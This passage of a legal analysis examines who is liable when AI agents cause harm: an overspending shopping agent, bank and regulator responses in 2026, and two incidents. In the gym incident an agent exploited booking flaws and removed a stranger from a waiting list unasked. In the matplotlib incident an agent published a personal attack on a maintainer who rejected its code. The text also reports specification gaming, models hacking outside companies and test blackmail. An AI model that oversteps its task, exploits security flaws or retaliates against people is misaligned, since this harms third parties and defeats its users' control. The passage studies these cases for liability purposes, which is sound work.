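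If the agent spends €900 on a chair after the user allowed €300, liability depends on what the user consented to. For most online payments, European banks must verify the customer in two independent ways, such as by phone and fingerprint, and link the approval to the exact amount and payee. A user who approved €900 in the bank's app has authorised the payment, even if they tapped without reading.

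An agent may also pay without this check, because some payments are exempt. The user could then argue that they consented to €300 at most. If a court agreed, the payment would be unauthorised, and under PSD2 the user would bear no loss unless they had acted fraudulently, because the bank did not require the check. The bank would argue that the user consented by connecting the card to the agent. If the agent passed the check itself with codes the user had shared, the bank could also argue that the user was grossly negligent. There appears to be no court ruling on an AI agent.

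Another PSD2 rule may help even if the payment was authorised. For payments made through the shop, including card payments, the payer can reclaim the full amount within eight weeks if they did not fix the exact amount in advance and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. This suits a user who gave an agent only a rough budget, although the bank could argue that the checkout page fixed the amount at €900.

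Under PSD2, the developer can also bear the loss if it is licensed as a payment initiation service, a business that starts transfers from customers' bank accounts at their request. The user's bank first refunds the unauthorised transfer. It can then recover the money from the developer if the developer was responsible.

The EU is replacing these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation, on which negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. It has a long transition period, so national laws based on PSD2 still govern payments in late 2026. The agreed text gives refunds to customers tricked by fraudsters impersonating their bank, but this will not help a user whose own agent exceeded a budget.

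In the EU, the easiest solution for the chair is to return it under consumer law. People who buy online can generally withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for return postage. US federal law has no such general right, so a user there depends on the shop's returns policy. The European right has exceptions, including hotel bookings for specific dates and food that spoils quickly, so it would not have covered Fowler's eggs.

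### What banks and regulators did in autumn 2026

In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The following month, several American banks restricted outside agents. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), Citi does not let these agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital banking platforms. Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said that it would also block outside agents.

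In addition to their concerns about liability, lenders had told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, Albu reports. This would benefit customers but cost banks money.

In November, banks changed their terms and conditions to cover AI agents. According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer, starting November 24. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes a more strongly worded clause from the full agreement, under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Citibank's new terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to Song (2026), in *Citibank customers responsible even if their AI agent is hacked*, an article on the Korean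 news site WikiTree.

These terms make little difference to the user with the $900 chair, who would probably have been liable anyway. They matter more when a criminal takes over the agent, but they are also weakest then, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away their rights under it. A bank therefore cannot turn a theft into an authorised payment by calling it one in its terms. An earlier version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for whatever their human delegates did, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", but only where the law allowed this.

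Unenforceable terms can still harm customers who believe them and never ask for a refund. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave agents access to their accounts.

The banks' restrictions also leave a large gap. Citi's ban and Wells Fargo's new terms apply to agents that use the bank's own website or app, but an agent can pay with a card saved at a shop, as Operator did, without logging in to the bank.

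Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the new terms, that the banks are building AI assistants of their own. Liability could then, oddly, depend on who supplied the assistant. If a customer told the bank's own assistant to transfer $300 and it transferred $900, the customer could call this an incorrect transfer, which Regulation E requires the bank to investigate and correct. If an outside agent made the same mistake, the customer would probably bear the loss.

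At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would be a big change in the United States, where Regulations E and Z mainly divide losses between the customer and the bank or card issuer. The developer bears a loss only if someone makes a separate claim against it. Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims of that kind. The association suggests that developers, shops and banks agree on private rules, as the card networks did.

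### Signed mandates and what they prove

A bank can usually see what an agent spent, but not what the user told the agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to supply that information through signed records called mandates. If the user will be away when the agent buys, the user signs an intent mandate in advance, such as one for a desk chair costing at most $300. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate that lists the exact goods and the price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

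The user's device produces each cryptographic signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the user's key signed the mandate and that nobody has changed it since. In Fowler's case, no signed mandate for eggs would have existed, so a shop that required one would have refused the order.

The main benefit of the mandate is probably prevention. If the shop or the bank checks the $900 price against the $300 mandate, it can reject the payment. If the payment goes through anyway, the mandate is good evidence that the agent broke its limit, but that may not get the user a refund. Better proof of the limit does not help debit card customers, because the commentary on Regulation E makes them liable even when everyone agrees that the person they trusted exceeded the limit.

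The mandate is more useful for a credit card, where apparent authority matters. A shop that received a signed limit of $300 could hardly have believed the agent had authority to spend $900. But a mandate can also hurt the user, because someone who signs one for "a good chair, up to $1,000" and then dislikes the $900 chair the agent buys has given the bank written proof of consent.

Accurate records can also fail to settle a dispute. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the developer has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge, but none of these records connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used a valid access token,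 a digital pass that the user approved weeks earlier for other shopping.

The article proposes that the developer turn each request into specific limits, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases. The user would approve these limits, and the shop and the payment service could check them before each action. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated a task. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require a record that connects the companies' systems.

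Even a complete record would not settle who pays for the chair. Card networks could decide that in their own rules. For example, they could make the shop pay if it accepts an order that exceeds a signed mandate, or make the developer pay if its agent never showed the shop the mandate.

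## An agent that removed a stranger from a gym waiting list

A user whose agent overspends can at least complain to a bank or card issuer. A stranger whom the agent harms usually has no contract with the user, the developer or the model maker, so must rely mainly on negligence law. An incident at a gym in Melbourne is a good test of that law because the agent clearly wronged someone but caused only a tiny loss.

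Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry, wanted a place in a gym class that often filled up. In April 2026 he asked an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to get him one. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, he had already used the agent to manage his email and book restaurants. The agent got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and booked him into classes months ahead.

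Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for an upcoming class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent replied that it had tested this on the person in first place and that "it actually went through". It had removed that person from the list, although Bird had not asked it to remove anyone, and this moved him from fourth to third.

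Bird told the agent to reverse the removal, but it could not. Men's Fitness explains that the booking software checked whether someone had permission to make a reservation or join a waiting list, but apparently not whether they had permission to cancel. The agent could therefore remove the other member but not restore their place, and the member would have had to rejoin at the end of the list. Bird then had the agent write an email reporting the flaw to the software's vendor, and approved the email before the agent sent it.

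### Doubts about the account

Most of this story comes from Bird and from messages his agent wrote. Information Age reported that many readers were sceptical because his employer sells AI products to other businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists his original post, which appeared on the website of Affinda, an Australian AI company. He later deleted the post without explanation and declined a BBC interview. ABC News, the Australian broadcaster that publicised the case on August 10, did not name the gym or the vendor, and the vendor would not discuss security matters. Nobody appears to have published the vendor's records, which could confirm that a member lost their place.

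A later experiment makes the story more plausible. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the security firm Aikido built a mock gym-booking system with similar flaws and ran the same model on it ten times, using an April version of OpenClaw. The agent got around the booking limit in nine runs and cancelled another customer's reservation in two, although the researchers never told it to exploit a flaw. They had left the model's extended reasoning off, and said the model would probably have refused more often with it on.

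The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, published advice on the case the day after the ABC report. ASD (2026) treats it as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its literal objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve their actions, especially those that may affect other people. It advises organisations that develop online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. Courts can treat official guidance as evidence of what a careful person would do, but this advice is weak evidence of what Bird should have done in April because it was not published until August.

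### What the removed member would have to prove

A statute in Victoria, which includes Melbourne, sets out much of the test for negligence. A person who failed to take a precaution is negligent only if they knew or should have known of the risk, the risk was not insignificant, and a reasonable person would have taken the precaution. The court weighs how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it and the social value of the activity. Losing a place on a gym waiting list is not serious, but preventing it might have taken only one more sentence in Bird's message.

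Probably nobody predicted that an agent would cancel a stranger's place to find out whether it could, but courts do not usually require such a precise prediction. In a 1963 case from Edinburgh, workers had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing there when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable.

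The result therefore depends on how generally the court describes the risk. If the defendant need only have foreseen that an agent may do something unexpected, nearly all harm by agents is foreseeable, and negligence becomes close to strict liability. Almost no claim will succeed if the defendant must have foreseen this particular flaw. A reasonable middle course would be to ask whether the defendant should have foreseen that an agent seeking a scarce place might take it from someone else.

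The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also makes liability depend on foreseeability. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it concludes that a developer or deployer could be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Bird could count as a deployer because he set up the agent. The taskforce thinks liability is unlikely when a bad actor misuses the AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant should have prevented the misuse. Its statement concerns English law, but Australian courts consider English reasoning on negligence.

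The member would also have to overcome the rule against recovering pure economic loss, but Australian courts apply it less strictly than English ones. In 1999 the High Court of Australia let potato growers recover their losses from a company that had supplied diseased seed potatoes to a neighbouring farm. The growers' own crops were healthy, but they could no longer sell them in Western Australia, which banned potatoes grown near an outbreak. Several judges stressed that the company knew of the risk to an identifiable group and that the growers could not have protected themselves.

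That reasoning supports the member's claim against Bird, because only three people were ahead of him on the list and none of them could have protected themselves from his agent. It gives much less support to a claim against OpenClaw's author or Anthropic, whose products could affect almost anyone with an online booking.

### Whether Bird's second request changes his position

Bird has a good defence to any claim about the first request. Someone who asks an agent to fill in an online booking form has little reason to expect it to exploit a security flaw.

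His position was worse when he asked about the waiting list, because he knew by then that the agent had bypassed one of the gym's limits. He should also have realised that people move up a waiting list only when someone ahead of them leaves or is overtaken, so the agent's success would probably disadvantage another member. He could have told it to report back before changing anything.

In Bird's favour, he asked a question rather than giving an order. A human assistant would probably have answered it without touching the list. He might also have imagined a legitimate method, such as asking the gym for priority. And an agent that books too far ahead for its user has not yet interfered with anyone else's reservation. A court could accept these points, but carelessness would still be much easier to prove for the second request than for the first.

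Causation is straightforward, because the agent would not have removed anyone if Bird had not asked about the list. He later reported the flaw, which protected other members, but this helps him only partly because a person who has caused a problem may also have to take reasonable steps to limit the damage. The obvious step was to ask the gym's staff to put the member back, and no report mentions that he did. The section on Amazon v. Perplexity covers whether he also broke computer-intrusion law.

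### The author of OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the software gives a model tools, internet access and the ability to plan "without strong guardrails". The member could argue that a reasonable developer would have made it ask for approval by default before changing anything that belongs to someone else.

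Steinberger told the magazine that this could have happened with any harness, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools. That is a weak defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most of their competitors' boats had no working radios either.

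He also said the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse to do such things. The member could reply that an author who relies on the model to refuse should have a second safeguard in case it does not.

The member would find it harder to show that Steinberger owed a duty of care. OpenClaw is free and runs on its users' own computers, so its author can't see what their agents are doing or stop them. The people those agents might affect are too numerous to identify, and a court would probably be reluctant to make a developer of free software liable to all of them for lost money. But the liability disclaimer in an open-source licence would not bind the member.

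### Anthropic as the model maker

The member's strongest evidence of foreseeability is against Anthropic. The company published a system card, a safety document, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. TechRepublic reports that Anthropic warned in it that the model could at times be "overly agentic" when coding or using a computer, and take risky actions without first seeking permission. Anthropic therefore knew of the general risk about two months before the incident.

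The warning also helps Anthropic, because developers and users could learn from it why they might need a confirmation step. But it did not protect the gym member, who had no reason to read it and no control over the agent. The member would still have to identify another precaution that a reasonable model maker would have taken, such as further training or a block on certain requests.

Aikido's experiment suggests that a fairly cheap test would have revealed the problem, although it took place in August and does not prove what Anthropic knew in April. Anthropic could reply that it cannot simulate every badly secured website, and that Bird and OpenClaw decided what the model could access.

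In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had attacked outside companies during tests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another, sharing exploits and passwords, before they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. These disclosures also came too late to show what was foreseeable in April, but a developer, or even a well-informed user, would find it much harder to call a similar incident in December 2026 unforeseeable.

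### The booking-software vendor

Carelessness is probably easiest to prove against the vendor. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, ranked missing checks of this kind first in its 2023 list of API risks, according to TechRepublic. The vendor had apparently put such checks on other actions, so adding one to cancellations should not have been expensive. The risk was also easy to foresee, because the check exists to stop one customer from cancelling another's booking.

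The vendor might argue that Bird's agent was the real cause of the loss. A deliberate act by an outsider can break the chain of causation, but this argument is weak when the defendant's job was to keep the outsider out. Shafiabady similarly describes fragile infrastructure as the "real risk" and notes that AI only found the weakness faster than a human would have.

The vendor presumably has a contract with the gym, and the gym has one with its members. These contracts could weaken a member's negligence claim against the vendor, because Australian courts are less willing to allow negligence claims for economic loss when the claimant could have protected themselves by contract. However, a gym member signing a standard form usually cannot negotiate for protection as a large company buying a building can. The member's negligence claim is therefore arguable, though a contract claim against the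 gym would be easier.

### Vicarious liability and the alternatives

All of these claims depend on proving that a human or a company was careless. If Bird had sent an employee to the gym who crossed the member's name off the list, the member could have sued Bird without proving that Bird himself had done anything wrong. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable when one of its drivers blocked a rival's bus and damaged it. The company had expressly forbidden its drivers to do this, but it still had to pay because the driver had been doing his job, though badly, for the company's benefit.

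Bird's agent also broke the rules to do what he wanted, but it was not a person, so it committed no wrong for which he could be vicariously liable. Australia's High Court is also unlikely to extend vicarious liability to software. In 2024 it refused to hold a Catholic diocese vicariously liable even for abuse by a priest, because he was not an employee.

A legislature could still create a similar rule for agents, but the comparison with employees is a weak argument for making the user liable. Employers are liable partly because they control the work, profit from it, and can insure against accidents or raise prices to cover them. Few of these reasons apply to someone who wants a place in a pilates class. They mostly apply to a company that sells agents to millions of people, though not to the author of free software.

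Under Yao's sorting rule, the agent would probably count as an independent contractor, because it removed the member to get Bird what he had asked for. The member would then have to sue the developer instead of Bird.

Others compare agents to animals, which also act on their own and cannot pay damages. Under the traditional common-law rule, keepers of wild animals are strictly liable for the harm they cause, but keepers of tame animals are strictly liable only if they knew the animal had a dangerous tendency. The early booking could count as a warning to Bird of such a tendency, as a dog's first bite does for its owner. Unlike a dog, though, an agent acts on a user's request to get a place in a class, and its behaviour depends on a company that trained it and can update it. The rule also developed for physical injuries and damage to property, so it would not readily cover a lost place on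 a list.

The user would pay under the employee analogy, the developer would pay under the contractor analogy, and either might pay under the animal analogy, depending on who counts as the keeper. The analogies don't give a court a way to choose among them. It seems better to ask directly what each person or company should have done.

### Yao's Reasonable Agent standard

Yao answers that question for developers with a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which consists of confirmation steps, transparency, runtime checks on the agent's actions as it works, and action logs. In the Melbourne case, some of these safeguards would have worked much better than others.

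A confirmation step would have prevented the loss if it had made the agent ask Bird before cancelling another member's place. But many products ask for approval only before a purchase or a message, and the cancellation was neither. The agent said it was running a test, so the developer would have had to require approval for any action that affected someone else, even a test.

A runtime check could have enforced a rule that the agent may cancel only its own user's reservations. The check has to run outside the model, because a model that has found a shortcut may also generate a reason why the shortcut is allowed. Meta's Sentinel is a commercial example of this design. The check must recognise whose reservation it is, which is difficult because websites label their data in many different ways.

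Transparency helped less here. The agent told Bird about the removal only afterwards, when it could not undo it. Its explanation of the early booking had given him a useful warning, which he could have acted on before asking about the list. An action log would not have prevented the removal either, but it could show what Bird asked and what the agent did, and the removed member could use it against the developer or Bird.

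These safeguards have drawbacks. Frequent requests for approval make an agent less useful and encourage users to approve by reflex. A runtime check can block legitimate actions and may require a second model, which costs money to run. Detailed logs record a user's private life. Anyone running open-source software can also remove the safeguards, and a court would then have to decide whether the author is still responsible.

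A court applying Victoria's test would weigh these costs against the risk. It could reasonably expect a large company to provide all four safeguards and the author of a free program to provide only safe default settings. The standard could also become too easy to satisfy if courts treated it as a checklist, because a developer might add a vague approval button and claim to have met it.

### What the member could realistically recover

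The member would probably recover very little. If the class cost 30 Australian dollars and someone first on the waiting list had an 80 per cent chance of getting in, the lost chance would be worth 24 dollars. Courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance. In 1911 an English court upheld an award of £100 to a woman whom a theatre manager had wrongly kept out of the final round of a contest for acting jobs. But she had a contract with the organiser, whereas the gym member has none with Bird, Steinberger or Anthropic. Ordinary annoyance does not count as damage in a negligence claim.

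Even if a claim succeeded, the damages might have to be split among the defendants, because Victorian law generally makes each one pay only its own share of an economic loss caused by carelessness. Suing a foreign model maker for a share of 24 dollars would make no sense.

The member might not know there was anyone to sue. To them, losing their place on the list could have looked like a glitch. The evidence was in the vendor's records and on Bird's system, and the incident became public only because Bird wrote about it.

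The gym is the most practical place to complain. Australian consumer law requires businesses to provide services to consumers with due care and skill, and the gym may be responsible for the software it chose. Consumers can also claim for disappointment under that law, as the High Court allowed in 2020 for a man whose luxury river cruise became largely a bus tour because of floods. Someone who missed a pilates class is more likely to get a free session and an apology than damages.

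The claim would be very different if the agent had caused a physical injury, for example by removing a patient from a waiting list for a scan, where the delay allowed a tumour to spread. The rule on pure economic loss would no longer apply, and the damages could be large enough to pay for experts to examine the model and the logs. But the patient would still have to prove that someone had been careless, and also that the delay had made the illness worse.

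## An agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

The law protects a person's reputation more readily than a place on a gym waiting list, because the rule against claiming pure economic loss does not bar a claim for defamation, the tort of publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published a long personal attack on a programmer, Scott Shambaugh. The agent's user denies ordering the post or reading it before it was published, which raises the question of how far users are responsible for what their agents write.

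Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the software. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a surge of poor AI-written proposals had led the project to require that each contribution involve a human who understands the code.

An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that, by its own figures, made one operation 36 per cent faster. Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes the proposal as clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the closed proposal. The post accused him of prejudice and of rejecting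 the code out of insecurity. A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), listed the agent's steps, including researching "the target" and making the attack "a permanent public record". The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

### The user's instructions

The user came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the statement Shambaugh published, the user had told the agent to find projects, fix bugs, respond to comments and blog frequently, including about its dealings with people on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The user's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the user usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to its post, the user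 wrote only "you should act more professional". The user kept the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the user's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file that both the user and the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also included "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

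### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction or approval. The account was publicly active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. He thinks the agent researched and wrote its long posts too quickly for a human to have done it by hand. The user's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trying to cause trouble.

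Shambaugh puts the chance that the user ordered the attack, or expected it and approved it, at 20 per cent. Nobody can verify the anonymous statement, the user could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, and the excitement about OpenClaw gave people a reason to pretend that their agents were autonomous. He gives the remaining 5 per cent to a human posing as an agent, and cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that humans were behind 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

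These estimates come from one man, the target of the attack, but he gives reasons for each. If the user ordered the attack, the legal analysis is simple, because someone who uses software to write and publish a libel is as responsible as someone who types it. The rest of this section assumes that the user's account is true. Even then, it is unclear who wrote the most combative lines in the personality file, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The user did not know when they were added, and the agent may have added them. A user who wrote those lines is easier to blame than one who never checked the file.

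### Publication and identification

Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that American claimants must show a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault and damages. The statement must also be about the claimant, which Shambaugh could easily prove because his name was in the attack's title.

He could also prove that people read the post, but he would have to show that the user published it. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1977 summary of the law, a person can publish a statement negligently as well as deliberately. The user told the agent to create a website and post on it often. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses a similar case in which a user tells an agent to send an email. The user can foresee that the agent will write and send it, and so might be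 responsible if the email is defamatory.

The user could argue that they asked the agent to blog about code, not about people. That argument is weaker because the instructions also covered the agent's interactions on GitHub, where it was bound to encounter the people who reviewed its work.

### Which statements were factual

In 1990 the US Supreme Court refused to exempt all opinions from defamation claims. A newspaper column had implied that a school wrestling coach lied under oath, and the Court held that he could sue because the accusation could be proved true or false. But a claimant can't sue over a statement that nobody could prove false, and a writer who states true facts and draws a harsh conclusion from them is usually not liable.

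Most of the post was about Shambaugh's motives. That part began with "Here's what I think actually happened" and included claims that the proposal had threatened him and that he had lashed out. Readers would probably take this as an angry writer's guesswork. The accusations of prejudice are also likely to count as opinion, especially for readers who followed the link from the closed proposal and could see what Shambaugh had written there.

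A few statements were claims of fact. The post claimed that Shambaugh had hidden other bots' comments, which a court could check. It also claimed that he closed the proposal because he had decided that AI agents were unwelcome, not because anything was wrong with the code. This was partly true, since he did close it because the contributor was not human, but the post omitted his reasons. Shambaugh explains that he had reserved the task for beginners to learn on, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. An omission can make a true statement misleading, but American courts ask whether the statement was substantially true, and this one may have been.

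Shambaugh also writes that the post presented "hallucinated details" as truth, though he does not list them. In a lawsuit, he would have to identify each one and, because the subject is of public concern, prove it false.

A dispute between neighbours in Tennessee is a clearer case of defamation. In the Tennessee Court of Appeals' *Ronald Austin v. Angela Kay Plese*, a woman had written on Facebook that her neighbour had a conviction for deadly conduct with a gun. He had pleaded guilty to "deadly conduct", but only as part of a deal in a drink-driving case that did not involve a gun. According to Day on Torts' *Defamation based on Facebook post affirmed*, the trial court awarded $95,100, and the appeal court removed $20,000 for reputational harm and upheld the rest. If the agent's attack on Shambaugh had invented a criminal conviction, his claim would be much stronger. As it is, an American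 court might well dismiss the claim because the attack contained no false statement of fact, without deciding whether the user was at fault.

### Fault and the unread post

If Shambaugh found a false factual statement, the standard of fault would depend on whether he is a private individual or a public figure. Private individuals generally have to prove negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the current Restatement project on defamation, which requires fault "amounting at least to negligence" about whether the statement was false. Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

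Shambaugh was probably a private individual. Programmers may have known his name, but the attack made him widely known, and the Supreme Court held in 1979 that defendants cannot turn someone into a public figure by attacking them. If a court decided he was a public figure anyway, the actual malice rule would make the user nearly safe, because recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, and someone who has not read a statement has no doubts about it. A user who suspected a falsehood and deliberately avoided finding out could still be liable. Under this rule, a user whose agent writes about politicians and celebrities takes a greater legal risk by reading the drafts than by ignoring them.

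Under the negligence standard, not reading the post is a much weaker defence. The agent was already reporting comments to the user, who could have used those reports as an informal confirmation step. Instead, the user told it to stop asking. Yao, who discusses this case, would base the user's liability on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. Yao adds that a user's informed choice of an autonomous mode can increase their share of the blame, but does not excuse a developer whose design lets an agent publish factual allegations without review.

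The user could argue that nobody would have expected the attack. Shambaugh calls it the first of its kind, the agent's job was to fix code, and its personality file discouraged obnoxious behaviour. Anthropic had reported the year before that models threatened blackmail in its tests, but it described those scenarios as contrived.

This argument holds for the post's hostility, but the fault element concerns falsity. By February 2026 it was common knowledge that language models make up facts. A careful person would check what a model wrote about named people before it was published, or stop the model from writing about them. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that existing law can handle AI-generated defamation because liability depends on whether a person made a mistake or knowingly continued to publish the material, not on who composed it. It cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who makes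 the same point about companies, whose mistakes may lie in the technology they build instead of the words they write. This user's mistake would be telling a text generator to run a public website and declining to check its posts before they appeared. A jury could therefore find the user negligent if the post contained a false factual statement.

### Leaving the post online

Shambaugh could also argue that the user became responsible by leaving the post up. In a 1952 California case, someone had written an insult about a woman on a tavern wall. Her husband asked the bartender to remove it, but the bartender was busy and left it there. The appeals court held that a jury could find that the tavern's owner had republished the insult. Under the Restatement (Second), people are similarly liable if they knowingly and unreasonably leave defamatory material on property they control.

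The user controlled the website and knew from the agent's reports that the post had angered people. Shambaugh soon published a detailed reply, so the user could have read which claims he disputed. The user still left the post up for six days, a long time given that deleting it takes a minute.

Holding the user liable for leaving the post up is difficult for two reasons. Most American states treat a web post as a single publication that occurs when it first appears, so leaving it up does not give the claimant a new claim against its original publisher. The argument is therefore useful mainly if a court decides that the user did not originally publish the post. Shambaugh also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. He could hardly claim for harm the post did after that request, although the request would not excuse the user's earlier inaction.

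English courts have accepted a similar argument about websites. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that a company hosting a blog might become a publisher of defamatory comments if it left them up after a complaint, according to the UK Human Rights Blog. The claim failed because the likely damage over a short period was trivial.

### Damage

In a US defamation case on a matter of public concern, a private claimant who proves only negligence must also prove actual injury, such as humiliation, distress, a damaged reputation or lost income. Shambaugh reported that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. He also worried that an employer's AI tool might find the post and describe him as prejudiced.

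Shambaugh does not report losing a job or any money, and he wrote that he could "handle a blog post". He spent hours on a reply the day the attack appeared, and says the reply has worked "for now". A prompt reply protects a reputation far better than a lawsuit that takes years, but it also reduces the damage a claimant can prove.

### The same post in Canada and England

Shambaugh would have a better chance under Canadian law, which Reingold, Danaher and Burns apply to a similar case in *When AI Speaks for Itself* (2026). A claimant must show that the words would lower their reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, referred to the claimant and reached someone else, but does not have to prove carelessness or intent. Reingold and colleagues suggest that someone who gives an agent roles and objectives, or fails to add safeguards, may have assisted in the publication and so be liable for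 it. On that view, the instruction to blog often could be enough to create liability.

The defendant must also prove that factual statements are true, so the user would have to find evidence that Shambaugh had hidden other bots' comments. The user's best defence in Canada would be fair comment, which protects opinions on matters of public interest and would cover much of the post.

English defamation law also imposes strict liability, so not knowing that a statement was untrue is no defence, according to Digitalis, a reputation-management firm. But the claimant must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, and Shambaugh's successful reply would make that difficult. It is also uncertain who counts as the publisher of an agent's words. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers that this depends heavily on the facts of each case, according to Shoosmiths'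 *New tech, old law part 2*.

In England, not reading the post could even hurt the user's defence. The Defamation Act 2013 protects an opinion that an honest person could have held on the facts, but the defence generally fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold that opinion. A user who insists that they never read the post comes close to admitting that they did not hold the opinion in it. The rule is different when another person wrote the words, but an agent is not a person. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) also doubts that honest opinion can protect fabricated AI output, because nobody can show that software believed anything.

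The user might instead claim innocent dissemination, a defence for people who helped to spread a statement without being its author, editor or commercial publisher. The law firm CMS considers it an open question whether AI providers can use it. A defendant who relies on it must prove that they took reasonable care. Carelessness therefore matters in England too, but the burden of proof is on the user, who would find it hard to reconcile "dont ask me" with reasonable care.

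### Why a lawsuit would be difficult

There appears to be no report of a lawsuit over the post. Shambaugh would first have to identify the user. He considers it impossible in practice to find out whose computer an OpenClaw agent runs on, because anyone can set one up without registering. American claimants can, however, sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to hand over account details. GitHub, the model makers and the company that rented out the server might hold an email address or a payment record. But courts often protect the identity of anonymous speakers until the claimant produces evidence of a valid claim, so Shambaugh would have to identify a false statement of fact before he knew whom he was suing.

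The evidence is also incomplete. The user switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Each company might hold part of the record, and which one's model wrote the attack is not publicly known. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the user deleted the virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The remaining evidence is the account's public activity, the user's statement and two copies of the personality file, one of which lacks the last few lines.

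Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the missing log. When OpenClaw runs on a private server, the user controls the log. American courts can already penalise people who destroy evidence when they should expect a lawsuit, and someone who has just apologised to the victim of a widely reported attack should probably expect one.

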